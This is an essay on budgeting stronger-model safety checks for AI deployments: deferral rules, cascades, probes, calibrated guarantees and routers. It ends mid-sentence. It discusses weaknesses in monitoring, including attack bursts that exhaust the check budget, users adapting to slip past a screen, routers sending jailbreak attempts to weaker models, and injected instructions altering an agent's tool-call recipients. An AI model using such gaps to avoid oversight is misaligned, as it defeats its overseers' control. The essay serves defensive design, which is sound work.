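A company with a fixed budget should pass on the cases where a check by the stronger model prevents the most loss per dollar. These often differ from the cases that look most dangerous and from those where the cheap model's score is least certain.

Suppose a provider can afford the stronger guard on 5% of its traffic. For each exchange, the benefit of a check is

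gain = expected loss if the screen decides − expected loss if the stronger guard decides

Both losses include false alarms as well as missed harm. The provider should pass on an exchange when

gain ÷ price of the check > cut-off

To see why, suppose the provider spends a dollar on checks that prevent $3 of loss, when the same dollar would prevent $10 on exchanges it leaves unchecked. Moving the dollar prevents $7 more. The provider can keep moving money this way until every check it buys prevents more loss per dollar than any check it skips. The cut-off is the lowest return per dollar among the checks it buys. With an unlimited budget, the cut-off is $1 of prevented loss per dollar spent, because any check that saves more than it costs is worth buying. If the budget can't cover all of those checks, the cut-off is higher.

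Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive a simpler version for two classifiers, where the more expensive one may handle only a set share of cases. Limiting the share has the same effect as applying a fixed penalty for each case passed on, so the best rule is to pass on a case when the second classifier's chance of being right exceeds the first one's by more than the penalty.

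That version assumes that all mistakes are equally serious and all checks cost the same, which is rarely true of guards. At the round prices used earlier, reading a 25,000-token conversation costs ten times as much as reading the 2,500-token example exchange, so checking it has to bring ten times the gain to be equally worthwhile.

### Four requests and two checks

Suppose the shop's screen blocks any request with a risk score of 0.5 or more and allows the rest. Four requests arrive, and the shop can afford to have the stronger guard decide two of them.

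| Request | Risk score | Screen's decision | Chance screen is right | Chance stronger guard is right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: help writing fake courier messages | 0.95 | block | 95% | 96% | 1 point |
| B: a refund that depends on a courier record neither guard can see | 0.60 | block | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| C: a refund that depends on an obscure clause in the shop's rules | 0.45 | allow | 55% | 90% | 35 points |
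| D: a polite request for the address on an order | 0.10 | allow | 90% | 98% | 8 points |

Escalating the two cases with the highest risk scores, A and B, prevents 0.01 mistakes on average. Escalating the two with the most uncertain scores (those nearest 0.5), B and C, prevents 0.35. Escalating the two where the stronger guard is most likely to correct the screen, C and D, prevents 0.43.

The size of each loss matters too. If a wrong refund costs $10 and giving a stranger a customer's address costs $500, checking C saves $3.50 and checking D saves about $40. A shop that can afford only one check should check D, even though the screen is probably right about it.

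The simpler rules work in some systems. In the cascades of the previous section, the screen never blocks anything by itself, so any exchange it doesn't pass on goes through. If the stronger guard also catches the same share of harm everywhere, all harms are equally serious, and all checks cost the same, the gain from escalating an exchange rises with its risk score, so the provider should escalate the exchanges with the highest scores. Escalating those with the most uncertain scores makes more sense when the screen can both allow and block.

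### Chow's reject rule

The uncertainty rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. Chow's system could decline to classify a pattern, and the question was when it should. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and a rejection *c*. If a case is harmful with probability *p*, the better of the two possible answers is wrong with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. The system should therefore reject when

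*c* ≤ *p* ≤ 1 − *c*

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of *c* = 0.2, where the system decides alone only if *p* is below 0.2 or above 0.8. Applied to the shop, this rule passes B and C on. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) adds that the penalty for a rejection has to be higher than for a right answer and lower than for a wrong one. Otherwise the system would always reject or never reject.

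In a cascade, rejecting a case means sending it to a costlier model. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024) applies Chow's rule to language models in this way, with a constant penalty for calling the larger one. But that penalty leaves out any mistake the larger model then makes. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the first model's confidence is enough to decide which cases to pass on if the second model is equally reliable on every case. Confidence can fail as a guide if the second model is a specialist, if the correct labels are partly random, or if the incoming cases have changed since training. Request B shows the problem with random labels, since nobody can judge it from the text.

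Unequal losses also change which cases are uncertain enough to pass on. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove that the best policy has two thresholds when the cheap check's scores are accurate probabilities. In the earlier example, a missed harm costs $500, a false alarm costs $1 and a check by the stronger guard costs $0.0125. If a request has probability *p* of being harmful, allowing it costs *p* × $500 on average and blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × $1. If the stronger guard is always right, the provider should allow requests with a risk below 0.0025%, block those above 98.75% and pass everything in between to the stronger guard.

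If the budget can't cover that many checks, the provider has to raise the cut-off. At a cut-off of 40, each check has to save at least $0.50, so the provider allows requests with a risk below 0.1% and blocks those above 50% without checking either group. A request with a 2% risk is well worth checking, although a rule based on distance from 50% would treat it as nearly certain to be safe.

All of this depends on the accuracy of the scores. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A provider can also look for a better sign of uncertainty than a single score. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps. It counts the steps on which a probe's score falls close to its decision boundary,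 and the probe was much less accurate on texts with many such steps. However, its second stage is a larger probe rather than a stronger guard.

### Predicting a correction

To apply the gain rule, a provider has to estimate how well the stronger guard would do before paying for it. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, tried this with doctors and an algorithm that both looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs. They ranked the photographs by the predicted difference between the doctors' errors and the algorithm's. Doctors alone were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm alone about 4%. The error rate fell to about 3.5% when the algorithm handled some of the photographs and the doctors spent the time this saved on the rest.

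*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to two safety guards, with 1 and 8 billion parameters. On one test set, the small guard scored 67% on a measure that combines precision and recall, and the large one scored 71%. A perfect selector that used the large guard only on cases where it corrected the small one would have raised the score to 81% while sending 5.09% of cases to the large guard. The pair would beat the large guard alone because the small guard gets some cases right that the large one gets wrong.

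In practice, a selector has to choose cases without access to the right answers. Lee and colleagues trained one on the small guard's internal activations, using examples labelled by whether the large guard would correct the small one. It scored an average of 0.50 at identifying those cases across six test sets, compared with 0.35 for a rule based on the small guard's uncertainty, though the uncertainty rule did better on one of the six. With the trained selector, the pair was about as accurate as the large guard alone, so it missed most of the improvement possible with perfect selection.

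### The 2025 study of high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues built the best-known cascade that escalates cases based on uncertainty. Their probes, described earlier, detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. To make the training data, they had GPT-4o invent high- and low-stakes situations and write user messages for each in varied tones, lengths and languages. They removed examples that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous and those whose stakes could be guessed from a few telltale words.

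Across six test sets, which included medical notes, tool use and mental-health conversations, the best probes ranked a random high-stakes conversation above a random low-stakes one more than 91% of the time. They did as well as the medium-sized language models mentioned earlier, but worse than prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters. None of these guards was stronger than the deployed model, which also had 70 billion parameters.

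In the cascade, the probe scored a whole batch of conversations. The language model then read those with scores closest to the median, and their final score was the average of the probe's and the language model's scores. The researchers varied the share passed on from 10% to 100% and plotted accuracy against computation. For most language models, the cascade beat both the probe and the language model alone. With one fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter guard, passing on only the 40% most uncertain cases and letting the probe decide the rest worked as well as having the guard read everything. With the strongest guard, the prompted 70-billion-parameter model, the cascade never exceeded the guard's own accuracy but came close with a fraction of the computation.

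These curves probably overstate how well the method works. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score fell near the boundary between high-stakes and harmless conversations. If only 1 conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, the median score would belong to a harmless chat, and the rule would spend the budget on similar chats. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may have learned GPT-4o's labelling patterns, although the people who checked the labels largely agreed with them.

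### Calibrate-Then-Delegate

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) chooses which cases to pass on by predicting how much the stronger guard would help, instead of using uncertainty. Its main test is one of the few in which a much stronger model (Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters) guards a small deployed one (Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters).

The method uses two probes on the deployed model's activations. One estimates the risk. The other estimates the value of escalation, which the researchers define as

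value = probability the guard gives the correct label − probability the risk probe gives it

If a conversation is high-stakes and the risk probe gives it 0.3 while the guard gives it 0.9, the value of passing it on is 0.6. A negative value means the guard would make the result worse. The researchers calculated these values on labelled examples and trained the second probe to predict them. In use, the system passes on a conversation when the predicted value exceeds a threshold, and the guard's score then replaces the risk probe's. The system decides as each conversation arrives, without waiting for a batch.

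The researchers chose the threshold on held-out data. They discarded any candidate that another beat on both cost and accuracy. They then tested the rest on separate cases, in order from fewest escalations to most, and stopped at the first that failed a statistical test. This gives a guarantee such as "with 90% confidence, the escalation rate will be at most 30%". The method can also guarantee a minimum accuracy while keeping escalations as low as possible.

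The tests used four of the datasets from McKenzie and colleagues, covering online harm, clinical notes, doctor-patient conversations and tool use. With escalations capped at 35%, the new method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the uncertainty cascade. Its chance of ranking a high-stakes conversation above a low-stakes one was also 4.0 points higher. Nearly all of the improvement came from the predicted values, since escalating the cases with the highest values in each batch, without the calibrated threshold, did almost as well.

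In one case, the risk probe correctly rated a note about a wrist scan as low-stakes, and the stronger guard would have got it wrong. The uncertainty rule passed the note on, but the value rule didn't. In another case, a user asked how to damage someone's car, and the risk probe confidently rated the conversation as low-stakes. Only the value rule passed it on. With a 20% limit overall, the uncertainty rule passed on 35% of the tool-use cases, where the guard helped least on average, and 11% of the online-harm cases, where it helped most. The value rule passed on about 8% of the tool-use cases and 32% of the online-harm cases.

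Predicting value also prevents wasteful spending on a poor guard. When the 1-billion-parameter model served as its own guard, it was less accurate than the probe. The value rule passed on only about 35% of cases, although the budget allowed 80%, and was more accurate than the uncertainty rule, which passed on the full 80%.

The guarantees held across 500 random divisions of the data. With the stronger guard and a 30% limit on escalation, the escalation rate exceeded the limit in 3% of trials, within the permitted 10%. When the method guaranteed at least 80% accuracy, it fell short in 5.6% of trials, compared with 43.6% for simply choosing a threshold that had reached 80% on past data. But the method escalated 45% of cases on average, compared with 21% for the simple approach, and in about a third of trials it found no threshold it could guarantee.

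Those are large shares for a company with a very cheap model. If Opus 5.5 checked 35% of Haiku 5.5's answers in the earlier example, the overhead would be about 1,260%. Half of the test data was high-stakes, so the gain may be quite different on ordinary traffic. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a guard that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate, so the provider would need a guarantee of recall rather than accuracy.

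### What breaks the guarantees

The guarantees in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* assume that future traffic resembles the calibration data and that each case is independent of the others. Ordinary changes, such as a new product, a holiday sale or an update to the deployed model, can break the first assumption and shift the scores. A threshold that used to pass on 5% of traffic may then pass on 8%, which would raise the bill for stronger checks by 60%. The estimates of where those checks help may also be out of date.

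Bursts of suspicious requests can also push escalations far over budget. Suppose a provider handles a million exchanges a day, can afford 50,000 stronger checks, and sets its threshold to escalate about that many. Chance alone would move the daily number of escalations by only a few hundred. But if scammers send 40,000 suspicious requests in one afternoon, 90,000 exchanges cross the threshold, and the provider must pay 80% more or leave 40,000 of them without a stronger check. If it checks them in order of arrival, the last 40,000 get no stronger check, however risky they are. Escalating a fixed number from each batch also fails, because a batch may contain more risky cases than that number.

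Users who adapt are harder still to plan for, because once they learn which requests get through, they will send more like them. Past data therefore understates the harm in exchanges the screen doesn't pass on. These users can also use up the budget by sending many borderline requests, though a limit on checks per account would make this harder.

An average guarantee can also hold while the most dangerous cases go wrong. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, studied agents whose tool calls contain several fields, such as the recipient and the text of an email. Hidden instructions in a web page or message might change any of them, but a changed recipient is usually much worse than a changed sentence. If a class of field makes up a share *s* of all fields, an overall limit on violations allows a rate of up to

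overall limit ÷ *s*

within that class. Fields that say where an action goes made up about 12% of the total, so a 1% overall limit could allow about 8% of them to go wrong. In one test with a 10% limit, the overall violation rate was only 2.9%, yet every attacked field of this kind got through.

The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each class, but this requires enough examples of each. By the researchers' formula, a 1% limit needs at least 99 calibration examples from the class. They had no more than 22 for passwords and other credentials, so they had to pool these with other high-risk fields. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) similarly gives each stage of a cascade its own error limit, so that a failing stage can be detected.

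### Holding back budget and recalibrating

A provider can keep its average spending on target by adjusting the cut-off as it goes. Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, does this for a router that chooses which model answers, so no guard is involved. The router subtracts a cost penalty from each model's score and updates the penalty after every request:

new penalty = old penalty + 0.05 × (recent average cost ÷ cost ceiling − 1)

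If recent spending is 20% above the ceiling, the penalty rises by 0.01 per request, and expensive models become less likely to be chosen. The penalty falls when spending is below the ceiling. In the tests, which included price changes and a model that got worse, the average cost never exceeded the ceiling by more than about 4%. When the budget covers a fixed number of tasks, a provider can instead compare the money left with the number of tasks left, as *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) does.

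A serious drawback of using such a controller for a guard is that it raises the cut-off during a burst of attacks, so the provider checks a smaller share of suspicious requests just when more of them are harmful. Suppose 1% of the requests in the burst would each cause a $500 loss, and the stronger guard catches 80% of those. Each $0.0125 check then prevents $4 of loss on average, so skipping checks because the day's budget has run out costs far more than it saves.

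It is better to set the budget over a longer period and hold some back. The provider with 50,000 checks a day could normally use 40,000 and save the other 10,000. After 30 days it would have 300,000 in reserve, enough for seven bursts of 40,000. Because the gain rule already ranks the ordinary checks, the provider would give up only the least valuable fifth of them.

Recalibrating for cost is easy because it needs no labels. The provider can use last week's scores to find the threshold that would have passed on 5% of exchanges. Recalibrating for safety takes more work. hamel.dev's *Cut Classification Costs With a Model Cascade* describes a method called BARGAIN, which has a large model label about 500 records and then picks the cheapest threshold that meets an accuracy target. At $0.0125 each, those labels would cost about $6. But accuracy here means agreement with the large model, so the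 method misses the large model's own mistakes. And if 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 500 has about a 5% chance of containing a harmful one.

To be 95% confident that the cascade misses no more than 5% of harmful exchanges, a provider needs to test it on about 60 harmful examples and find no misses. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the provider would have to search about 600,000 exchanges to find that many. It could use known attacks or synthetic examples instead, but the guarantee would then apply only to harm of that kind.

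Kiyani and colleagues make no assumptions about traffic. After every strong check, their method adjusts its threshold for accepting answers if the answer was wrong, or its threshold for rejecting them if the answer was right. It also sends a few confident cases to the strong check at random, because otherwise nobody would notice if the confident decisions became wrong. On Sudoku puzzles, where the strong check was always right, the method solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle, while checking every step solved 44.2% with 5.32.

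The guarantee holds even if users adapt, but it is weak when harm is rare. If the provider randomly checks 1% of confident cases, the guaranteed miss rate comes within 5 percentage points of the target only after about 300,000 harmful cases. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, that takes 3 billion exchanges. The method could still help with frequent mistakes, such as wrong refund promises, because the provider would see enough failures to correct the thresholds in time.

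## When is it better to let the stronger model answer?

The stronger model should answer when prompts are long and answers short, because checking an answer then costs about as much as writing one. It should also answer when the cheap model makes so many mistakes that a guard would reject a large share of its drafts. Guarding is usually better value when answers are long or when the harm comes from what users ask for.

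At the round prices used earlier, an answer from the stronger model would cost $0.0225 in the example exchange. The cheap model's answer plus a check with a one-word verdict costs $0.0170, so guarding saves about a quarter. If the guard reasons for 300 tokens before giving its verdict, the total rises to $0.0245, which is more than the stronger model's answer would cost.

The stronger model has to read the prompt in either case, so that cost cancels out. Leaving aside the guard's policy, guarding is cheaper when

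prompt + 25 × reasoning < 15 × answer

with each quantity in tokens. Without reasoning, guarding wins as long as the prompt is less than 15 times as long as the answer. Adding 300 tokens of reasoning has the same effect as adding 7,500 tokens to the prompt, so the answer to a 2,000-token prompt would have to exceed about 630 tokens.

| Exchange | Cheap answer, one-word check | Cheap answer, check with 300 reasoning tokens | Stronger model answers |
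|---|---|---|---|
| Letter: 200 tokens in, 2,000 out | $0.0212 | $0.0287 | $0.0510 |
| Example: 2,000 in, 500 out | $0.0170 | $0.0245 | $0.0225 |
| Support reply: 10,000 in, 200 out | $0.0620 | $0.0695 | $0.0550 |

When Opus 5.5 guards Haiku 5.5, Haiku costs so little that the choice between guarding it and letting Opus answer depends almost entirely on how long the guard reasons. Opus would answer the example exchange for $0.0180 if it didn't reason. Guarding costs less than that until the guard writes about 380 tokens of reasoning.

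But Opus 5.5 always reasons, including when it answers. If it writes 500 tokens of reasoning first, its answer costs $0.0280, and guarding looks better again. A company has to measure on its own traffic how much the model reasons in each role, since it may reason more or less about a draft than about the original question.

The stronger model may need its own guard because, although it should make fewer mistakes about refunds, it could also give a scammer better help. If a second model of the same strength has to read every answer, the exchange in the round-price example costs $0.0350, about twice as much as using the cheap model with a guard. If OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter guard is good enough, it adds only about $0.0002.

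Blocking an answer also adds to the cost of guarding, because the customer still needs an answer. Suppose the stronger model writes a new answer whenever it rejects a draft. The average cost is then $0.0170 plus the rejection rate times $0.0225. If the stronger model rejects more than about 24% of drafts, the company would save money by having it answer everything.

### Before or after the cheap answer

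A company can also divide its traffic between the two models. It can use a router, which chooses a model for each request before either has written anything. Or it can let the cheap model answer first and call the stronger one only if the draft looks poor. Researchers call this a cascade too, but it chains answering models rather than guards, so "answer cascade" is clearer here.

If 30% of requests end up with the stronger model, routing costs an average of $0.0099 per exchange at the round prices, ignoring the router's own cost. An answer cascade costs about $0.0113, because the company also pays for the cheap drafts it throws away. In return, the cascade can evaluate the cheap model's actual answer, instead of predicting its quality from the question as a router does.

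Judging the draft has to be cheap. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* reviews several earlier methods, including AutoMix, which has the cheap model check its own answer, and Agreement-Based Cascading, which compares several answers and escalates when they disagree. With an almost free judge, the round-price cascade costs less than always using the stronger model, as long as it escalates fewer than 80% of requests.

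*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) used a small trained language model as the judge. It scored each answer, and if the score was too low, the question went to the next model in the chain. An optimiser chose the order of the models and the threshold at each stage. FrugalGPT matched the best single model at up to 98% lower cost, or improved on GPT-4's accuracy by 4% at the same cost. The 98% is a best case from a time when prices for commercial models differed by up to a hundredfold. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) notes that in FrugalGPT's detailed example, on a test set called HEADLINES, it matched GPT-4 at a fifth of the cost.

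*RouteLLM* (2024) trained routers to choose between a weaker and a stronger model before either one answered. The training data were about 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, and 120,000 synthetic examples. The routers estimated the chance that the stronger model's answer would beat the weaker model's, and used the stronger model only when that chance was high enough. In some tests this cut costs by more than half without lowering the quality of the answers.

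A router can't change its choice after seeing a poor draft, and an answer cascade has to start with the cheap model even when a question is obviously too hard for it. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) addresses both weaknesses by combining the two approaches in a method called cascade routing. At each step, the system can stop or call the model with the highest expected gain in quality for its cost. The paper derives the best strategy by maximising quality within a fixed budget, much as the gain rule does for guards. Its improved version of the ordinary cascade beat existing cascades by over 10% in several scenarios.

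LiteLLM, which makes software for managing calls to AI models, more recently tested how much routing can save on agents. It ran its router on 21 command-line tasks with three Anthropic models to choose from.

| Configuration | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 only | 7 of 21 | $4.24 |
| Sonnet 5 only | 12 of 21 | $9.76 |
| Router using simple rules | 14 of 21 | $11.11 |
| Router using GPT-5.4 mini | 16 of 21 | $14.34 |
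| Opus 5 only | 16 of 21 | $19.74 |

The router that used GPT-5.4 mini solved as many tasks as Opus 5 for 27% less. With only 21 tasks, a gap of two could easily be luck, and LiteLLM was testing its own product. LiteLLM also tried an older small model as the router. Showing that model the last three user messages instead of one raised its score from 14 to 16 but increased the total cost by 44%, mostly because it then chose Opus more often.

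Switching models within a task wastes some of the prompt cache, since one model can't use another's. With the better router, 78% of the text came from the cache, compared with 89% for Opus alone. If the stronger model takes over a conversation after 20,000 tokens on the cheap model, it must read all of them uncached, which costs $0.10 at the round prices. Reading them from the cache would have cost about $0.01 if the stronger model had handled the conversation from the start. Routing therefore works better at the start of a conversation than in the middle.

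A router can also cost a company more than giving everyone the cheap model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that switched to deeper reasoning when a question seemed to need it. That December, OpenAI removed the router for free and Go users and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presented this as a way to save money, while The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed to users' impatience with slow reasoning models. Automatic thinking is still a setting for ChatGPT Business customers.

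### Easy questions can be dangerous

A router trained for answer quality can be a poor safety device because it picks out the requests that the stronger model would answer better. Those are usually the difficult ones, and a request's difficulty is only weakly related to its danger. If a user asks for a threatening message to be made more polite, the router sends the request to the cheap model because the task is easy, while a hard but harmless algebra proof goes to the stronger one.

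The shop's polite request for the address on an order shows the same problem. Any model can copy an address out of a record, and a user comparing two replies would see no difference. Giving the address to a stranger could cost $500, but the router's training doesn't connect the request with that loss. People who vote on answers may even prefer the model that complies with a harmful request to the one that refuses.

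*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) found this pattern in routers trained on such votes. One router wasted money by sending every coding and maths question to the strongest model, including those a weaker model could have answered. It also added risk by sending attempts to get around safety rules to weaker models.

A company that wants to route for safety therefore needs a separate score for expected harm, trained on examples of harm. It can keep the quality router and let the safety score override it. The safety score has the same problem with rare cases as any other guard, but a false alarm is less serious because the user still gets an answer. In the round-price example, the company pays an extra $0.0180 for each false alarm.

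### Safety routing in ChatGPT

The best-known safety router is the one OpenAI announced in September 2025 for sensitive conversations. Most complaints about it came from people who had chosen and paid for a particular model, often GPT-4o. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* described many Reddit threads about the change and noted that users couldn't turn it off. One user complained of "secret safety routers and a model picker that's now basically UI theater".

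The Decoder reported that ChatGPT didn't tell users when it switched models, and that emotional or personalised prompts could trigger a switch. Such prompts come from a much wider group than the people in acute distress whom OpenAI had first mentioned. In a statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI replied that each switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. This only partly answers the charge of secrecy, since users have to suspect a switch before they ask.

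The extra computing probably cost OpenAI little, and the annoyance to users was probably the bigger drawback. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so together they make up at most 0.09% of messages. Sending them all to a model that costs five times as much would add about 0.4% to the bill. Even if the router also sent ten harmless messages for each sensitive one, the bill would rise by only about 4%.

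OpenAI soon found a cheaper solution. In October 2025 it retrained GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, with help from more than 170 clinicians. On a set of difficult mental-health conversations, the fast model scored 0.25 before the retraining and 0.94 after it, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1, the next model. GPT-5's reasoning model scored 0.47, so it was the better choice in September but no longer was after the retraining.

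OpenAI wrote both the test and the guidelines behind the training, so the scores may make the retrained model look better than it is. But clinicians also judged responses in difficult conversations, and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the topic. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precisely anyone can measure such an improvement.

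After the retraining, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 Instant handled these questions as well as the reasoning model, according to DigitPatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress*. OpenAI then began routing sensitive parts of conversations to Instant when a user had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model (OpenAI, 2025). Users got faster answers, and OpenAI no longer had to pay for long reasoning.

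This suggests a limit on how long a company should rely on a stronger model for one narrow kind of request. The conversations the router picks out show where the cheap model is weak, and once there are enough of them, the company can use them to train it. But the company needs experts to say what a good answer looks like, and a company that rents its model usually can't retrain it.

Routing prompts to a weaker model for safety can reduce performance more visibly. When Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity classifier, blocked prompts went to Opus 4.8. The classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Mercor tested the re-released Fable 5 on the software portion of APEX, its set of professional-work tests. Fable 5 scored 54.8%, about 10 points below its score at its June 2026 debut, while Opus 4.8 alone scored 45.3%.

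### Paying for advice

A stronger model can also give the weaker one a hint and let it finish, instead of checking its work or answering for it. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) proposes this because every escalation in an answer cascade means paying for a complete answer from the stronger model, so the cascade saves little when the weaker model often fails.

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) promotes a version of this idea for agents. The cheap model runs the task, calls the tools and writes everything the user sees. When it can't settle a decision, it calls the stronger model, which uses no tools. The stronger model reads the conversation so far and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, and the cheap model then continues.

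Anthropic and The Decoder have published these results:

| Cheap model and adviser | Test | Quality | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual (coding) | 2.7 points above Sonnet alone | 11.9% below Sonnet alone |
| Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | BrowseComp (web research) | 41.2%, against 19.7% for Haiku alone | 85% below Sonnet alone |
| Sonnet 5, Fable 5 | SWE-bench Pro (coding) | about 92% of Fable's score | 63% of Fable's cost |

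The last row comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, which also reports that Sonnet consulted Fable about once per task. In the second row, Haiku with an adviser still scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone. The saving in the first row is partly due to Sonnet using thinking when it worked alone but not when it had an adviser. Even without that difference, good advice can reduce the bill by steering the cheap model away from some approaches that would fail.

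Advice is expensive for a single answer. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the adviser typically writes 1,400 to 1,800 tokens, including its thinking. At 1,600 tokens and the round prices, advising on the example exchange would cost $0.0500, more than twice the cost of having the stronger model answer it. Anthropic describes the tool as a weaker fit for single questions because there is nothing to plan.

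Long tasks are different. With caching and at current prices, the 50-step task from the cost section costs about $0.30 if Haiku 5.5 does the work and consults Opus 5.5 after five steps and again at the end. It costs about $0.52 if Opus checks every step, and about $0.70 if Opus does the whole task. Either of the last two figures would rise by $0.30 if Opus also reasoned for 300 tokens at each step, while the first already includes Opus's reasoning.

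But an adviser is a poor substitute for a guard, because the cheap model decides when to call it and has no reason to do so when it hasn't detected its own mistake. Anthropic found that models tend to call the adviser too rarely on coding tasks, and that a short reminder raised the pass rate of Haiku 4.5 agents by about 7 points. On tasks where the agent normally calls the adviser much later, an early reminder lowered performance by 3 to 4 points, apparently because the adviser had too little to read.

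The cheap model can also ignore the advice. Developers can tell it always to consult the adviser before its first action that changes anything, but it may not follow that instruction. With Opus 5.5 as the adviser, the advice comes back encrypted, so the developer can't read it to see whether the cheap model went against a warning. A company that needs to stop a dangerous action should put a blocking check on that action, whether or not the agent has an adviser.

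### A rule for choosing

For a model's own mistakes, a company should choose the option with the lowest value of

running cost + cost of false alarms + remaining mistakes × loss per mistake

per exchange. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the cheap model's answers contains a mistake that costs $50. The guard has the usual 80% recall and 0.1% false-positive rate, and the stronger model makes a quarter as many mistakes as the cheap one. A router, whose own cost is negligible, sends a fifth of requests to the stronger model, and that fifth contains 70% of the cheap model's mistakes.

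| Option | Running cost and false alarms | Expected loss left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | $0.0045 | $0.0500 | $0.0545 |
| Cheap model with a one-word check | $0.0180 | $0.0100 | $0.0280 |
| Router | $0.0081 | $0.0238 | $0.0319 |
| Stronger model answers everything | $0.0225 | $0.0125 | $0.0350 |

Guarding is cheapest here, though not by much. The router would be cheaper if the chosen fifth contained more than about 80% of the mistakes, and upgrading would be cheaper if the stronger model made fewer than about a ninth as many mistakes as the cheap one. Upgrading also improves the ordinary answers. The table leaves out this benefit, but a company whose customers would pay for better answers should count it as income.

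A company should route when it can tell from a request that the cheap model will probably fail, and guard when the failure shows only in the answer. It should upgrade when mistakes are common across all its requests, or when answers are so short that checking one costs as much as generating a new one. Advice suits long tasks in which a few decisions matter most.

Better settings can make some spending on a stronger model unnecessary. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, describes a customer-support test in which Claude searched for a cheaper configuration, starting from Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 at low effort, with clearer rules about refunds and routing, got 90.5% of the held-out tickets right, compared with 78.6% for the original setup, at about a fifth of the cost. The saving is large, but the gain in accuracy is uncertain because the held-out set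 had only 14 tickets.

Prices per token can be misleading here. *Cost Optimization on the Claude API* (Lehrburger, 2026) recommends measuring the cost of a completed task, because a model with a higher price can be cheaper if it finishes in fewer turns. Martin gives the example of Fable 5.1, which at low effort matched the older Fable 5 at high effort on a coding test for a third of the cost.

When users deliberately misuse the model, upgrading to the stronger one could raise the expected loss even if it refuses more often, because each harmful answer it gives may do more damage. For example, if it answers half as many scam requests as the cheap model but each answer does three times as much damage, the expected loss rises by half. A company worried mainly about misuse should therefore keep the guard whichever model answers.

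## How much traffic should be reviewed when not all of it can be?

The right share depends on what the review is for. A large service can usually measure how often something goes wrong by reviewing well under 1% of its traffic. Reviewing about 5% will find most users who repeatedly misbehave, but stopping a single harmful act requires checking nearly all traffic. The table gives figures for a service with a million exchanges a day, using the $0.0125 check with 80% recall from the break-even example.

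| Purpose | Target | Sampling rate | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a fault | See about ten cases a month of a 1-in-10,000 fault | 0.33% | $42 |
| Find repeat offenders | 98% chance of catching an account that commits 100 bad acts | 5% | $625 |
| Stop single acts | 80% chance of stopping each one | 100% | $12,500 |

The first two kinds of review can wait, so batch prices would halve their cost.

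### Measuring how often something goes wrong

A fault that affects 1 exchange in 10,000 turns up about ten times in 100,000 random reviews, which cost $1,250. The precision of the estimated fault rate depends on the number of reviews and hardly at all on the share of traffic they represent. A service with a billion exchanges a month could estimate this rate by reviewing 0.01% of them. The shop, with 10,000 exchanges a day, would have to review everything for ten days.

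Ten cases give only a rough estimate, and the true rate could easily be half or twice as high. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many reviews. To have an 80% chance of showing that an update doubled the fault rate, the company would need roughly 290,000 reviews before the update and as many after it, at a total cost of about $7,250. If 100,000 reviews find no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate is about 1 in 33,000 by the 3 ÷ *n* rule, or 1 in 27,000 after adjusting for the guard's 80% recall.

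The guard's false alarms can distort the result more than chance does. In 100,000 exchanges, the example guard flags about 8 of the 10 faulty ones and 100 harmless ones, so a company that simply counted flags would overestimate the rate elevenfold. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of posts. The posts come from users, so there is no deployed model to compare the labeller with. The standard correction is

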